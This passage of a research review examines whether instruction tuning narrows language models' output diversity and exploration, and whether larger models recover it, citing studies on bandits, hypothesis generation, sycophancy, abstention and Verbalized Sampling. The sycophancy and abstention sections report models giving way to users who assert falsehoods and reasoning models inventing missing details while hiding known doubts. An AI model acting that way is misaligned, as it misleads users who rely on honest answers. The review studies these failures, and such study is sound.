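Only one experiment covers tuned models. Tuning lowered the entropy of the generated text and raised the loss on human text, and the largest tuned models ended up too predictable. In Qwen2.5, both changes were greater in the larger models. The larger Qwen2.5 models therefore lost more diversity as Cao and colleagues measure it, by the loss on human text, which rises when a model assigns little probability to what people write.

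This is weak evidence that size does not repair the damage, because the pattern did not hold consistently in other model families and the developers may have tuned each size differently. A model trained to write like an assistant will also assign lower probability to a story from Reddit, even if it can still write many different stories of its own.

The experiment also shows how calibration can improve while variety falls. A base model's text starts out too random, so moderate tuning can bring its entropy closer to its loss even as the loss gets worse. Lowering the sampling temperature has the same effect. Cao and colleagues prove that a model could in principle correct its entropy without raising its loss, by adjusting each token's probability according to how unpredictable the text after that token would be. Their procedure needs a separate predictor for every position in the text and every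 token in the vocabulary, so it is unusable in practice.

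## Do larger tuned models explore options and consider rival hypotheses more readily?

Suppose a car won't start and its owner asks a chatbot for help. A good adviser would list several possible causes, such as a flat battery, an empty tank or a faulty starter motor. It would also suggest checking something the owner hasn't tried, drop the battery explanation if the headlights are bright, and say when the description isn't enough to identify the cause. These are four different behaviours, and a model can be good at one and bad at another. A model shows none of them if it gives ten differently worded answers that all name the battery as the cause.

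Larger tuned models try more untested options than small ones and discover hidden rules more often, though the gains can stop at medium size. They are not clearly better at looking for evidence against their guesses, or at declining to answer. Most of this research leaves out base models, so it can't show whether tuning weakened these behaviours or whether greater size reduces that effect. The main exception is research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way to a user who is wrong.

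### Choosing among buttons

The usual test of exploration is the multi-armed bandit, in which a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and tries to get the highest total. Each turn, the player can take the best option found so far or try another that might be better.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave this task to tuned Gemma 2 models with 2B, 9B and 27B parameters. The prompt described a room with 5, 10 or 20 coloured buttons and listed the model's earlier choices and their rewards. Each button had a fixed average reward between 0 and 1, and each press gave that average plus random noise. The model had 50 presses.

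In the medium-noise version, the noise had a standard deviation of 1, so a button with an average payoff of 0.9 still gave a negative payoff on about 18 per cent of presses. A player who gives up on a button after one bad result may therefore miss the best one.

Action coverage is the share of options that the player has tried at least once. With ten buttons, the models reached these averages over 64 games:

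| Gemma 2 model | Coverage with written reasoning | Coverage without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 40% | 25% |
| 9B | 65% | 25% |
| 27B | 65% | 25% |

Going from 2B to 9B increased exploration only when the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing, and going from 9B to 27B did not increase it. Coverage, the share of buttons tried, stopped rising after about ten of the 50 presses. With 20 buttons, the largest models tried nine (45 per cent), which was more than the six or seven they tried when there were fewer buttons, but a smaller share of the total.

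A player who pressed buttons at random would try over 99 per cent of ten buttons and about 92 per cent of twenty, but would keep pressing bad ones. Schmied and colleagues therefore also measured regret, the gap between the reward the best button would have given and the reward the player collected. The models had clearly lower regret than random play.

The 27B model explored more when the options were named with numbers instead of colours, covering almost 90 per cent of ten options and 60 per cent of twenty. These figures come from a separate version of the task, not the one with buttons. Changing the labels raised the model's coverage of ten options by about 25 points, as much as increasing the model size from 2B to 9B had. Models may simply be more likely to work through numbered options in order.

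The study evaluated models at temperature zero by default, so any exploration came from how they responded to the history of the game, not from random sampling. Varied answers to the same prompt are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good exploration.

### Copying, greed and knowing better

Small and large models failed in different ways. Schmied and colleagues filled the history with up to 100 repeats of one choice to see whether the models would copy it. The 2B model chose the most frequent button 96 per cent of the time, even when another had given a higher reward. The 27B model did so only 14 per cent of the time, but it mostly chose the button with the highest reward among those it had already tried, rather than exploring the others.

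This greediness was not due to ignorance of a better method. The researchers asked the 27B model to follow the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which scores each button by adding an uncertainty bonus to its average payoff. In the paper's worked examples, the bonus is the square root of 1/n, where n is the number of times that button has been pressed. A button with a payoff of 0.3 on its only press scores 1.3, while one with an average of 0.6 over nine presses scores 0.93, so the algorithm chooses the button with fewer presses. An untried button has an infinite score, so it is always chosen first.

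The model's calculations identified the right button 87 per cent of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it pressed the highest-scoring of the buttons it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64 per cent). The study counts such a choice as greedy only if an untried button had a higher score, so each time the model passed over an untried button that its own calculations had rated higher.

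### Training a model to explore

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the 2B and 9B models on the game itself, with the payoffs they collected as the reward. Regret fell at both sizes. With ten buttons, the 2B model's coverage first dropped and then rose, ending 12 percentage points higher after 30,000 updates. Adding a one-point bonus for each new button raised coverage from about 50 to 70 per cent.

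Reinforcement learning usually had the opposite effect in mathematics, where it reduced the range of problems a model could solve in many attempts. The difference probably comes from how rewards were assigned. In mathematics, each attempt is rewarded separately, so a new method that fails receives nothing. In the bandit game, training credited each choice with all the rewards that followed it, so a choice with a poor first result could still be reinforced if it helped the model find a better button.

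Size was not the main obstacle either. In tests that focused on the 2B model, supervised fine-tuning on games played by the UCB algorithm reduced regret to about the algorithm's level. When the researchers raised the reasoning limit during reinforcement learning from 256 to 512 tokens, the 2B model caught up with the trained 9B model.

All the Gemma models were instruction-tuned, so the study can't show that tuning made them greedy. The researchers suspect that the copying comes from pretraining, but only a test of the base models could confirm that. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found a similar levelling-off with size in preliminary tests. Tuned 8B models from the Llama and Qwen families explored too little, while Qwen3 14B did about as well as Qwen3 32B. A brief search found no study that compares base and tuned models at several sizes on a bandit task.

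### Listing every explanation that fits

Suppose that disturbing part A of a machine affects B and C, disturbing B affects only C, and disturbing C affects neither A nor B. A must act on B, and B on C, but A may or may not also act on C directly. Two wiring diagrams therefore fit the evidence, and a careful investigator would mention both.

*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles of this kind in which software can list every explanation that fits the evidence. The three sets of puzzles involve causal diagrams, stacks of blocks seen from above, and logical rules linking two parents' traits to their offspring's. A model could make as many proposals as there were valid explanations. The paper measures validity (the share of proposals that fit the evidence), uniqueness (the share that did not repeat an earlier proposal) and recovery (the share of all valid explanations found).

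These are results for the hardest set of inheritance rules:

| Model | Validity | Uniqueness | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65% | 50% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 49% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 21% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 14% | 11% |

Llama's proposals fit the evidence about as often as GPT-5's, but Llama found less than a quarter as many of the possible explanations. In a separate analysis of the inheritance puzzles, none of the seven models found a valid rule with more than three logical operators until the researchers explicitly asked for complex rules.

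The strongest models also missed valid answers when puzzles had more of them. On puzzles with 160 valid causal diagrams, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 proposed only valid diagrams, but they found 71, 72 and 58 per cent of the 160, respectively.

GPT-5 must have had access to its earlier proposals, although Chen and colleagues describe the proposals as independent draws. A model that drew independently 27 times from 27 equally likely explanations would find about 64 per cent of them on average, but GPT-5 found 99 per cent of the valid explanations in a block puzzle of that size. The paper's formal description of the task also implies that models had this access. The models that repeated explanations therefore did so even though they had access to their earlier proposals.

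Fresh draws would make the problem worse. Suppose a model gives its K favourite explanations a combined probability of α. After N independent draws, the average number of different explanations it has found is at most

K + N(1 − α).

If a model's five most likely explanations have a combined probability of 80 per cent, 100 draws will produce at most 25 different explanations on average. If tuning raises that probability to 95 per cent, the limit falls to 10. This limit applies even to a larger model that might have learned a hundred valid explanations in pretraining.

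HypoSpace can't test whether size helps, because its seven models come from six developers and include no base models. When Chen and colleagues describe a failure that depends on "scale", they mean the number of valid explanations, not the number of parameters. Models that write out their reasoning generally did better, but they also tended to be newer and may have been larger.

### Looking for evidence against a guess

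In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told volunteers that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three numbers. Many guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and tested sets that fit their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. The real rule was any three numbers in increasing order. To discover this, a volunteer had to test a set that didn't fit the guess, such as 1, 2, 10, and learn that it still followed the rule.

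Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, adapted the game for language models. In each of 80 games, the model saw three numbers and had up to 45 turns. On each turn, it guessed the rule and proposed a new test. The researchers report the ratio of tests that did not fit the model's current guess to tests that did. The table converts this ratio into the share of all tests that did not fit. "Thinking" means the model wrote out its reasoning first.

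| Tuned model | Rule found, direct | Tests that broke the guess, direct | Rule found, thinking | Tests that broke the guess, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 6% | 26% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 14B | 23% | 42% | 34% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 33% | 41% | 12% |

Success rose with model size in both modes, and the rise from 8B to 32B is too large to be chance. The share of tests that disproved the model's guess did not rise steadily. In thinking mode, the 32B model tested against its own guess about as rarely as the 8B model did, yet it found the rule twice as often, so its advantage seems to come from better guesses rather than tougher tests.

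Tougher tests still appear to help. Across the models and prompts in the study, more frequent attempts to disprove a guess went with more rules found. Model family matters as well as size, since Llama 3.3 70B found only 21 per cent of the rules when answering directly, fewer than Qwen3 14B.

A test that fits a model's guess can still disprove it. If the model guesses "increasing numbers" and the rule is "increasing by two", then 1, 5, 9 fits the guess but breaks the rule, which shows that the guess is wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this objection, which later psychologists raised against Wason, but their hidden rules were generally broad, so tests that did not fit the guess were usually more informative. The study did not include base models, so a larger model's success in it does not show what tuning removed.

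### Changing a conclusion when the evidence changes

A model may gather the right evidence and then fail to act on it. For example, a model that reads that every key in a drawer opens the shed, and that a particular key is in the drawer, should conclude that the key opens the shed. If the second statement is withdrawn, it should change its answer to "uncertain".

*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) used small edits like this to test whether models revise their conclusions. Inertia is the share of cases in which a model that was right at first kept its answer after the edit made that answer wrong.

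| Tuned model | Episodes | Right before the edit | Right after | Inertia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 30 | 67% | 47% | 60% |
| Qwen3 4B | 20 | 65% | 45% | 60% |
| Phi-4-mini | 20 | 95% | 85% | 20% |

Qwen3 1.7B was right whenever an edit added support for the conclusion and wrong whenever an edit removed support or contradicted the conclusion. The even smaller Qwen3 0.6B answered "uncertain" after every edit, so it was sometimes right without any real revision.

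Dhanda takes the equal inertia of the two larger Qwen models as evidence that scale alone does not teach a model to revise. The samples are too small to be strong evidence. The 4B model had only 20 episodes, so its rate of 60 per cent must come from something like three cases in five or six in ten, and the two Qwen models did not face the same set of episodes. Comparing Qwen3 4B with Phi-4-mini is more informative, because they are about the same size and faced the same 20 episodes. The contrast between them suggests that models of similar size can differ a great deal in how readily they revise.

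*Belief Revision* (2024) covered a wider range of sizes and found that larger models did better, but even the best scored only about 50 per cent. The score averages results on cases where new information should change the conclusion and cases where it should not. A model that reasoned perfectly at first and never revised a conclusion would also score 50 per cent. Most of the open models almost never revised a conclusion, and the models that revised more often tended to do so when they shouldn't.

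More recent models can at least revise their beliefs in the right direction. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) showed models the results of invented experiments. Each model, on average, raised its belief in a hypothesis after supporting results and lowered it after opposing ones, but the size of these changes varied widely between models.

### Giving way to a user

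A model that changes its answer because a user insists on a falsehood is not being open-minded, since insistence is not much evidence. Early research suggested that size made this worse. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that larger models more often repeated a user's stated views, and that RLHF did not remove the tendency. The blogger nostalgebraist disputed this for OpenAI's base models in the 2023 post *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size*, which *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites.

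De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) made the most useful comparison since then in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, testing 56 open models, both base and tuned, with 0.3B to 32B parameters. They gave each model a question with one true and one false answer, and added a remark in favour of the false one. On average, models switched to the false answer 55 per cent of the time when the remark cited an expert, 47 per cent when a user claimed to be very sure, and 17 per cent when the user was very unsure.

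De Marez and colleagues separate two reasons why a model might keep its answer under pressure: a large truth margin and a small push. The truth margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the true answer's probability to the false one's before any pressure. The push is how far the pressuring remark lowers that margin. A push of 1.5 lowers the true answer's probability from 88 to 62 per cent in a model with a margin of 2, which keeps its answer, but from 73 to 38 per cent in a model with a margin of 1, which switches.

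Tuning could make small models more likely to switch, but it usually made large ones less likely to. Among base models, margins grew with size, but the same pressure also moved larger models slightly further. Among tuned models, margins grew faster with size, and pressure had less effect on larger models. The effect of tuning therefore changes with model size, in a direction most users would welcome.

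This does not show a recovery of open-mindedness, because De Marez and colleagues kept only questions on which the model already preferred the true answer, so ignoring the user was always right. Narrowing alone can produce the same result. In the earlier example of preference optimisation with β = 0.05, training multiplied the odds of a favoured answer by about 7.4, which adds 2 to the margin. This makes the model harder to mislead when the favoured answer is true, but also harder to correct when it is false.

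*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. It compared base and tuned models from three families by presenting them with false claims, such as that London is the capital of France, in 19 styles. Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models accepted fewer of these claims, and tuned models generally accepted no more than their base versions did. Tuned Qwen3 models, however, accepted most false claims at every size, and the tuned 8B model accepted them more often than its base model did. Because every claim was false, a model that ignored everything users told it would have had a perfect score.

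*Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) comes closer to testing good judgement, because it gave models correct opinions as well as incorrect ones. Larger models were less likely to abandon a right answer and, in most families but not Mistral, more likely to accept a correction. If larger models had merely become more stubborn, they would have accepted fewer corrections. But their tendency to correct themselves did not change consistently with size, and they tended to become more confident even when they replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

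Firmness over a long conversation is harder to interpret. In the debates in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), the tuned Qwen2.5 72B model kept its position under pressure for an average of 4.90 turns, compared with 0.83 for the 7B model. Base models also held their positions, but in the debates this was partly because they tended to repeat the same text each turn. Debate topics seldom have a settled answer, so a model that never changes its position could have good grounds for it or could be ignoring its opponent.

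Greater ability can also lead to new errors. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.1 followed false hints on 8 of 100 hard mathematics problems, while GPT-3.5 followed none. The paper attributes this to the weaker model's inability to construct an argument leading to the hinted answer. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 followed the hints 24 to 32 per cent of the time. The two models are several generations apart, so the difference can't be attributed to size.

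### Declining to answer

Sometimes the evidence leaves several possibilities open, and a model should say so. Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that larger and more heavily tuned models avoided questions less often. Later research also found that larger models were no more willing to hold back, but the trend with size was flat rather than declining.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise, some concern things nobody knows, and some leave out a necessary detail. For example, one question gives the dose of a dog's medicine in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much the dog should have, without giving its weight. A model passes if it points out the problem, asks for the missing detail or admits that it doesn't know.

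Kirichenko and colleagues compared tuned Llama 3.1 models at 8B, 70B and 405B, along with Llama 3.3 70B, and found that size had almost no effect on how often they abstained correctly. Models that were more accurate on answerable questions abstained more often on mathematics problems with missing information, but less often on questions about events after their training had ended.

Kirichenko and colleagues tracked the Llama 3.1 8B base model through each stage of the Tulu 3 recipe. Tuning generally made the model better at abstaining, but not when the question lacked a necessary detail, and the final RLVR stage made the model worse at abstaining. Because these results come from one base model, they don't show whether a larger model would have gained more or lost less.

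Additional training for reasoning did more harm. Two models with this training abstained 24 per cent less often, on average, than the tuned models they were built from. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the focus of reasoning training. Allowing more tokens for reasoning raised accuracy on answerable questions but generally worsened abstention further. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning, then invented the missing detail and gave a definite answer.

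*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models had internal signals that a problem could not be solved, but did not report this in their answers. Similarly, the 27B Gemma model in the bandit game calculated that an untried button was the best choice, then pressed one it had already tried. A larger model may be better at recognising that its evidence is incomplete, but it still needs training that rewards acting on that recognition.

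## Is the lost diversity easier to recover in larger models?

Instruction tuning may make a model's alternative answers rare without removing them. *Inducing Sustained Creativity LLM* argues that models still encode unconventional knowledge far from their most likely answers, but that standard ways of generating text hide it from users. If so, a large tuned model might tell the same joke ten times by default but ten different jokes with the right prompt.

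Changing the prompt brings back a lot of variety. Larger models don't consistently gain more variety from this than smaller ones, though they often lose less quality. There is little evidence on how model size affects most other remedies.

If a remedy worked better in larger models, that would not show that size alone restores diversity. Suppose a small model gives four different answers in ten tries at an ordinary request, and a special prompt raises that to six, while a large model goes from two to seven. The prompt adds five answers in the large model and only two in the small one, but without it the large model still gives less varied answers.

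### Asking for answers with their probabilities

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that needs no access to a model's internals. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for a single joke. Software then separates the five answers and either keeps them all or picks one at random according to the stated probabilities. To collect 30 jokes, it makes the request six times. In one variant the model reasons step by step before it answers, and in another the user stays in the same conversation and asks for five more.

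The user can also ask only for answers with a probability below some limit, such as 10 per cent. When the researchers lowered this limit for Gemini 2.5 Flash, its answers became more varied.

The argument for the method starts with a completely narrowed model, which gives only its most likely reply to any prompt. A prompt for one joke always produces the same joke. A prompt for five always produces the same list, and picking from that list at random gives each joke a 20 per cent chance. With a prompt for five jokes and their probabilities, the list can include weights such as 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent, and picking by weight could reproduce how often the base model would generate each joke.

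The proof shows that a weighted list can match the base model's distribution, but not that a tuned model will write the right weights. Larger models might write more accurate weights, which is one way size could help. In one check, Claude 4 Sonnet's probabilities for the 50 US states, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appears in a public pretraining corpus. Its probabilities may be less accurate for jokes. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that tuned models' stated confidence in their answers was badly calibrated at every size they tested.

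### Do larger models gain more?

Measured by embedding distance, creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse with Verbalized Sampling as with direct requests. When asked directly for a joke about cars, one model told the same joke five times, but it told five different ones with Verbalized Sampling.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also report that diversity gains are 1.5 to 2 times as large in larger models as in smaller ones. This claim is based on two pairs of closed models, GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-4.1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their developers have not published the models' sizes, so which model is larger is inferred from the product names.

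The paper's detailed results support the claim for poems but not for stories or jokes. This table shows how the standard version of the method changed diversity and quality, both scored out of 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the quality.

| Task | Pair | Diversity, smaller model | Diversity, larger model | Quality, smaller model | Quality, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | GPT-4.1 | +6.4 | +4.6 | −4.6 | −4.9 |
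| Poems | Gemini 2.5 | +6.2 | +14.8 | −3.8 | −0.6 |
| Stories | GPT-4.1 | +10.4 | +10.2 | −6.7 | −5.2 |
| Stories | Gemini 2.5 | +12.4 | +11.2 | −3.0 | +0.1 |
| Jokes | GPT-4.1 | +36.6 | +33.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| Jokes | Gemini 2.5 | +37.6 | +36.8 | −2.3 | −1.2 |

The larger model gained more diversity in only one of these six comparisons. Averaged over all three versions of the method, the larger models gained 11.7 points in poems and the smaller ones 6.9. The smaller models gained more in stories (13.4 points versus 12.9) and jokes (37.1 versus 34.9).

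The larger models finished with more varied answers in all six comparisons, but they had also started with more varied answers. In NoveltyBench, by contrast, larger models usually gave less varied answers. Diversity scores for the jokes may also have been close to a ceiling, since all four models reached 58 to 67. The smaller models, which started lower, would then have had more room to improve.

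There is better evidence that more capable models lose less quality when their writing becomes more varied. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost almost no quality in poems or stories, while Flash lost three or four points. The GPT-4.1 pair shows no such pattern in poems. GPT-4.1's largest gain in diversity, 15 points, came when it reasoned before writing poems, but their quality fell by 8.1 points.

The results for Llama 3.1 70B also fit poorly with the idea that more capable models gain more variety. Its poems from direct prompting had the lowest quality score of the nine models tested, but the standard version raised its diversity by 15.6 points, which tied with DeepSeek-R1 for the largest gain. Llama's quality fell by 7.2 points, the largest loss, while DeepSeek-R1's rose by 4.4.

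The researchers followed a 70B Llama model through the Tulu 3 tuning recipe to measure how much of its original diversity Verbalized Sampling recovers. The base model's poems scored 45.4 for diversity. After DPO, the model kept 24 per cent of that when asked for poems directly and about 67 per cent with Verbalized Sampling. This is strong evidence that a tuned model can still produce many of the alternatives it no longer offers by default. But the test covers only one model size. Running it on the 8B Tulu 3 model would show whether the larger model recovers a greater share.

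### Most of the gain comes from the list

Verbalized Sampling asks for several answers together and also asks for their probabilities. The first seems to matter much more. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked eight models 40 questions such as "Name a US state" and collected 100 answers to each. Direct requests produced 10 per cent of the correct answers on average. Asking for lists of 20 produced 64 per cent, and asking for lists with probabilities produced 67 per cent.

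People's ratings of jokes show the same pattern. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of jokes scored 1.83 with direct requests, 2.93 from lists, and 3.01 from lists with probabilities. Adding probabilities made more difference for poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 in the same order.

In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu and colleagues tested this independently and found that the probabilities added little and sometimes made the results worse. They asked an 8B Llama model and GPT-4o to list every possible answer to each of a set of simple questions, with and without probabilities. These are the coverage scores, in per cent, for up to 50 answers.

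| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| List, in the user's prompt | 88.6 | 89.8 |
| List with probabilities, in the user's prompt | 89.8 | 84.3 |
| List, in the system prompt | 72.0 | 68.1 |
| List with probabilities, in the system prompt | 79.2 | 68.6 |

The last row uses the original Verbalized Sampling prompt, placed in the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message). It did worse than asking for a list in the user's prompt. Adding probabilities also helped the 8B model more than GPT-4o, both in the system prompt and in the user's prompt. This goes against the claim that more capable models gain more, since GPT-4o is the more capable model and probably much larger. However, two models from different developers are weak evidence about size.

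Asking for lists can also make the totals look random when the lists themselves are not. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues had models roll an imaginary six-sided die 600 times, in lists of five, the totals for each number were much closer to even than when the models gave one roll per request. A model could achieve this by listing five different numbers each time. Five rolls of a real die are all different only about 9 per cent of the time, so even totals don't show that the model has learned to behave randomly.

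### Asking again

Users often just ask for another answer. For NoveltyBench, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind Verbalized Sampling) compared four ways of getting eight answers to each of their 100 hand-written requests:

- They sent the same request eight times in separate conversations.
- They reworded the request each time.
- They added a system prompt telling the model to give every user a novel answer.
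- They kept one conversation going and asked for a different answer each time, so that the model could see what it had already said.

Rewording and the system prompt helped only a little. Asking again in the same conversation worked far better. With this method, all three models tested (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro) roughly matched the variety of answers from eight people, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored higher than the people on the measure that also counts quality.

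The comparison somewhat favors the models, because each could see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them, while the human answers came from eight different people. It also provides little evidence about the effect of size, since all three were leading commercial models from different companies.

The tests of Verbalized Sampling included the same approach, and the larger models gained more from it on factual questions. Asking for one answer per turn raised the share of correct answers found from 6 to 42 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini and from 9 to 53 per cent for GPT-4.1. The share rose from 12 to 55 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 12 to 64 per cent for Pro. With 40 questions, differences of this size are only suggestive, and they may reflect the larger models' better ability to keep track of a conversation with 100 answers in it. When the models could write 20 answers at once with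 probabilities, the smaller model in each pair gained slightly more.

Results from two Llama models are another hint that larger models benefit more from seeing their earlier answers. The 70B model gave far fewer different answers than the 8B model when NoveltyBench sampled each answer in a separate conversation, but nearly as many when Liu and colleagues had both models write lists. The 70B model may therefore have kept many alternatives that it rarely chose as a first answer, though the two models come from different releases.

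Both lists and repeated requests depend on someone asking for more than one answer. If a thousand people each ask a chatbot once to name their horse, none of them sees the others' answers, and many may get the same name.

### Asking in another language

Changing the language of a prompt can shift the opinions a model expresses. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) asked models to estimate what percentage of people would choose each answer to 144 World Values Survey questions, then compared the estimates with real responses from each country. The score is 1 for a perfect match and falls as the model assigns more of the percentage to the wrong options, or to options further from the right ones.

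For Qwen2.5 72B, switching from English to Chinese raised the match with Chinese respondents from 0.827 to 0.844, and switching to German raised the match with German respondents from 0.854 to 0.882. Across all the models, countries and prompting methods tested, using the local language improved the match in over 82 per cent of cases.

More capable models did not consistently benefit more from the change of language. For Germany, it raised GPT-3.5's score by 0.015 and GPT-4's by 0.030 but lowered GPT-5's by 0.003. GPT-5 started with the highest score, so it had less room to improve. For their main comparison of open models, Liu, Kaneko and Chu chose the largest release in each series, so those results can't separate the effect of size from differences between model families.

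A model can match the average opinion without reproducing the spread of opinions. Suppose half of a country's people choose 1 on a four-point scale and half choose 4. A model that splits evenly between 2 and 3 has the right average but predicts none of the answers people actually gave. Liu, Kaneko and Chu's measure would score it 0.67, so it does penalise this mistake. But the model is only describing how other people would answer, so it could describe an even split correctly and still give every user the same opinion when asked for its own.

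### Changing how the software samples

Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy that doesn't change the prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues varied the temperature from 0.4 to 1.4 for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. At these settings, Verbalized Sampling balanced diversity and quality better than direct requests, and changing the temperature as well improved the balance further.

The same temperature restores less diversity in a narrower model, because a nearly certain token stays very likely at higher temperatures. If larger models narrow more, they will need higher temperatures to bring back the same alternatives, which increases the risk of gibberish.

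Other sampling rules limit which tokens the software can draw. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a set total, such as 95 per cent. This prevents nonsense, but if one token has a probability of 99 per cent, it removes every alternative. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) examines why existing rules like this often fail to recover meaningful diversity.

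These rules also act on single tokens, so they often change an answer's wording without changing its idea. *Intent Factored Generation* addresses this by having the model first write keywords or a short summary, at a higher temperature to encourage different ideas, and then write the full answer from that plan. For a story about a bear, the first step might produce "circus, escape" in one run and "winter, hunger" in another.

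Chat templates may also restrict variety, as Zhang, Yu and colleagues note, citing *The Price of Format* (Yun and colleagues, 2025). Removing the template could therefore help, and it might help larger models more. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, the template accounted for a bigger share of the damage to calibration in the larger model of each of three families. But calibration and variety don't always change together, so a greater benefit for larger models remains a guess until someone measures variety with and without the template at several sizes.

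Developers can also combine a base model with its tuned version, which *Sampling More, Getting Less* lists as an existing remedy. For instance, the base model could write several openings and the tuned model could finish them. The variety would come largely from the base model, so varied results would not show that the tuned model had kept its own diversity. Larger pairs of models might still do better if their base models were more varied, as larger base models were in the story-writing tests of *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*.

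### Training for variety

Prompting for variety has to be repeated each time, whereas a change in training can make a model's responses more varied by default. *NoveltyBench* cites *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin et al., 2025) as an early attempt to do this by changing preference optimisation.

The rarer an answer is in the reference model, the larger the bonus this kind of training must give it. Under the formula for RLHF's target, with β at 0.05, a bonus of 0.02 for the rarer of two equally good answers evens out a 60–40 split, but a 99–1 split needs 0.23. Model size affects the bonus needed here only if it changes those starting probabilities.

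*PRISM* (2026) presents a training method that lets users increase a model's variety when they want it. With this change in training, models found more correct solutions in mathematics and programming for the same amount of computation. Reinforcement learning that started from a *PRISM* model also preserved variety, while variety collapsed when it started from a model trained with ordinary SFT.

Varied training data can help too. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 math problems, either by direct request or with Verbalized Sampling, and fine-tuned smaller models on them. These are the models' average scores on three math tests.

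| Student model | Before training | Direct problems | Verbalized Sampling problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B base | 30.5% | 31.4% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3 4B base | 40.7% | 34.5% | 45.5% |

Repetitive problems made the 4B student worse but not the 1.7B student, so the larger one had more to gain from varied problems. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the problems, the advantage of varied ones was again greater at 4B (5.9 points, against 3.8 at 1.7B), but the difference between the two sizes was smaller. These scores measure accuracy, and the students' own outputs may not have become more varied.

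*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, by Skobelev, Fithian and Han, gives the clearest evidence that training can correct the amount of variety. They divide how often two independent model answers to the same prompt match by how often two answers from the target population match. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and a ratio below 1 means they vary too much. For example, if people split evenly between two answers, two of them will agree half the time. If the model splits 90 to 10, two of its answers will agree 82 per cent of the time, so the ratio is 1.64.

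The researchers fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on people's answers to three large surveys. Before training, three of the four had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. With enough examples, all four came close to 1 on every survey. For programs, the researchers used a broader measure that counts partial similarity. The models started between 0.74 and 1.64, on both sides of the human level of 1, and training moved them towards it.

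The researchers also prove that the gap between the two match rates is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. If training reduces that divergence to 0.01, for example, the match rates can differ by at most 0.1. Training on more human answers can therefore bring a model's variety close to the human level, but training on more preference data is not guaranteed to, because the target of preference optimisation may be narrow.

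This limit is the same for a model of any size. A larger model might get close to the target with fewer examples, but models of 2 to 4 billion parameters cover too small a range to test that. The survey training also taught the models how people answer, so it doesn't show that they still had those answers after their original tuning.
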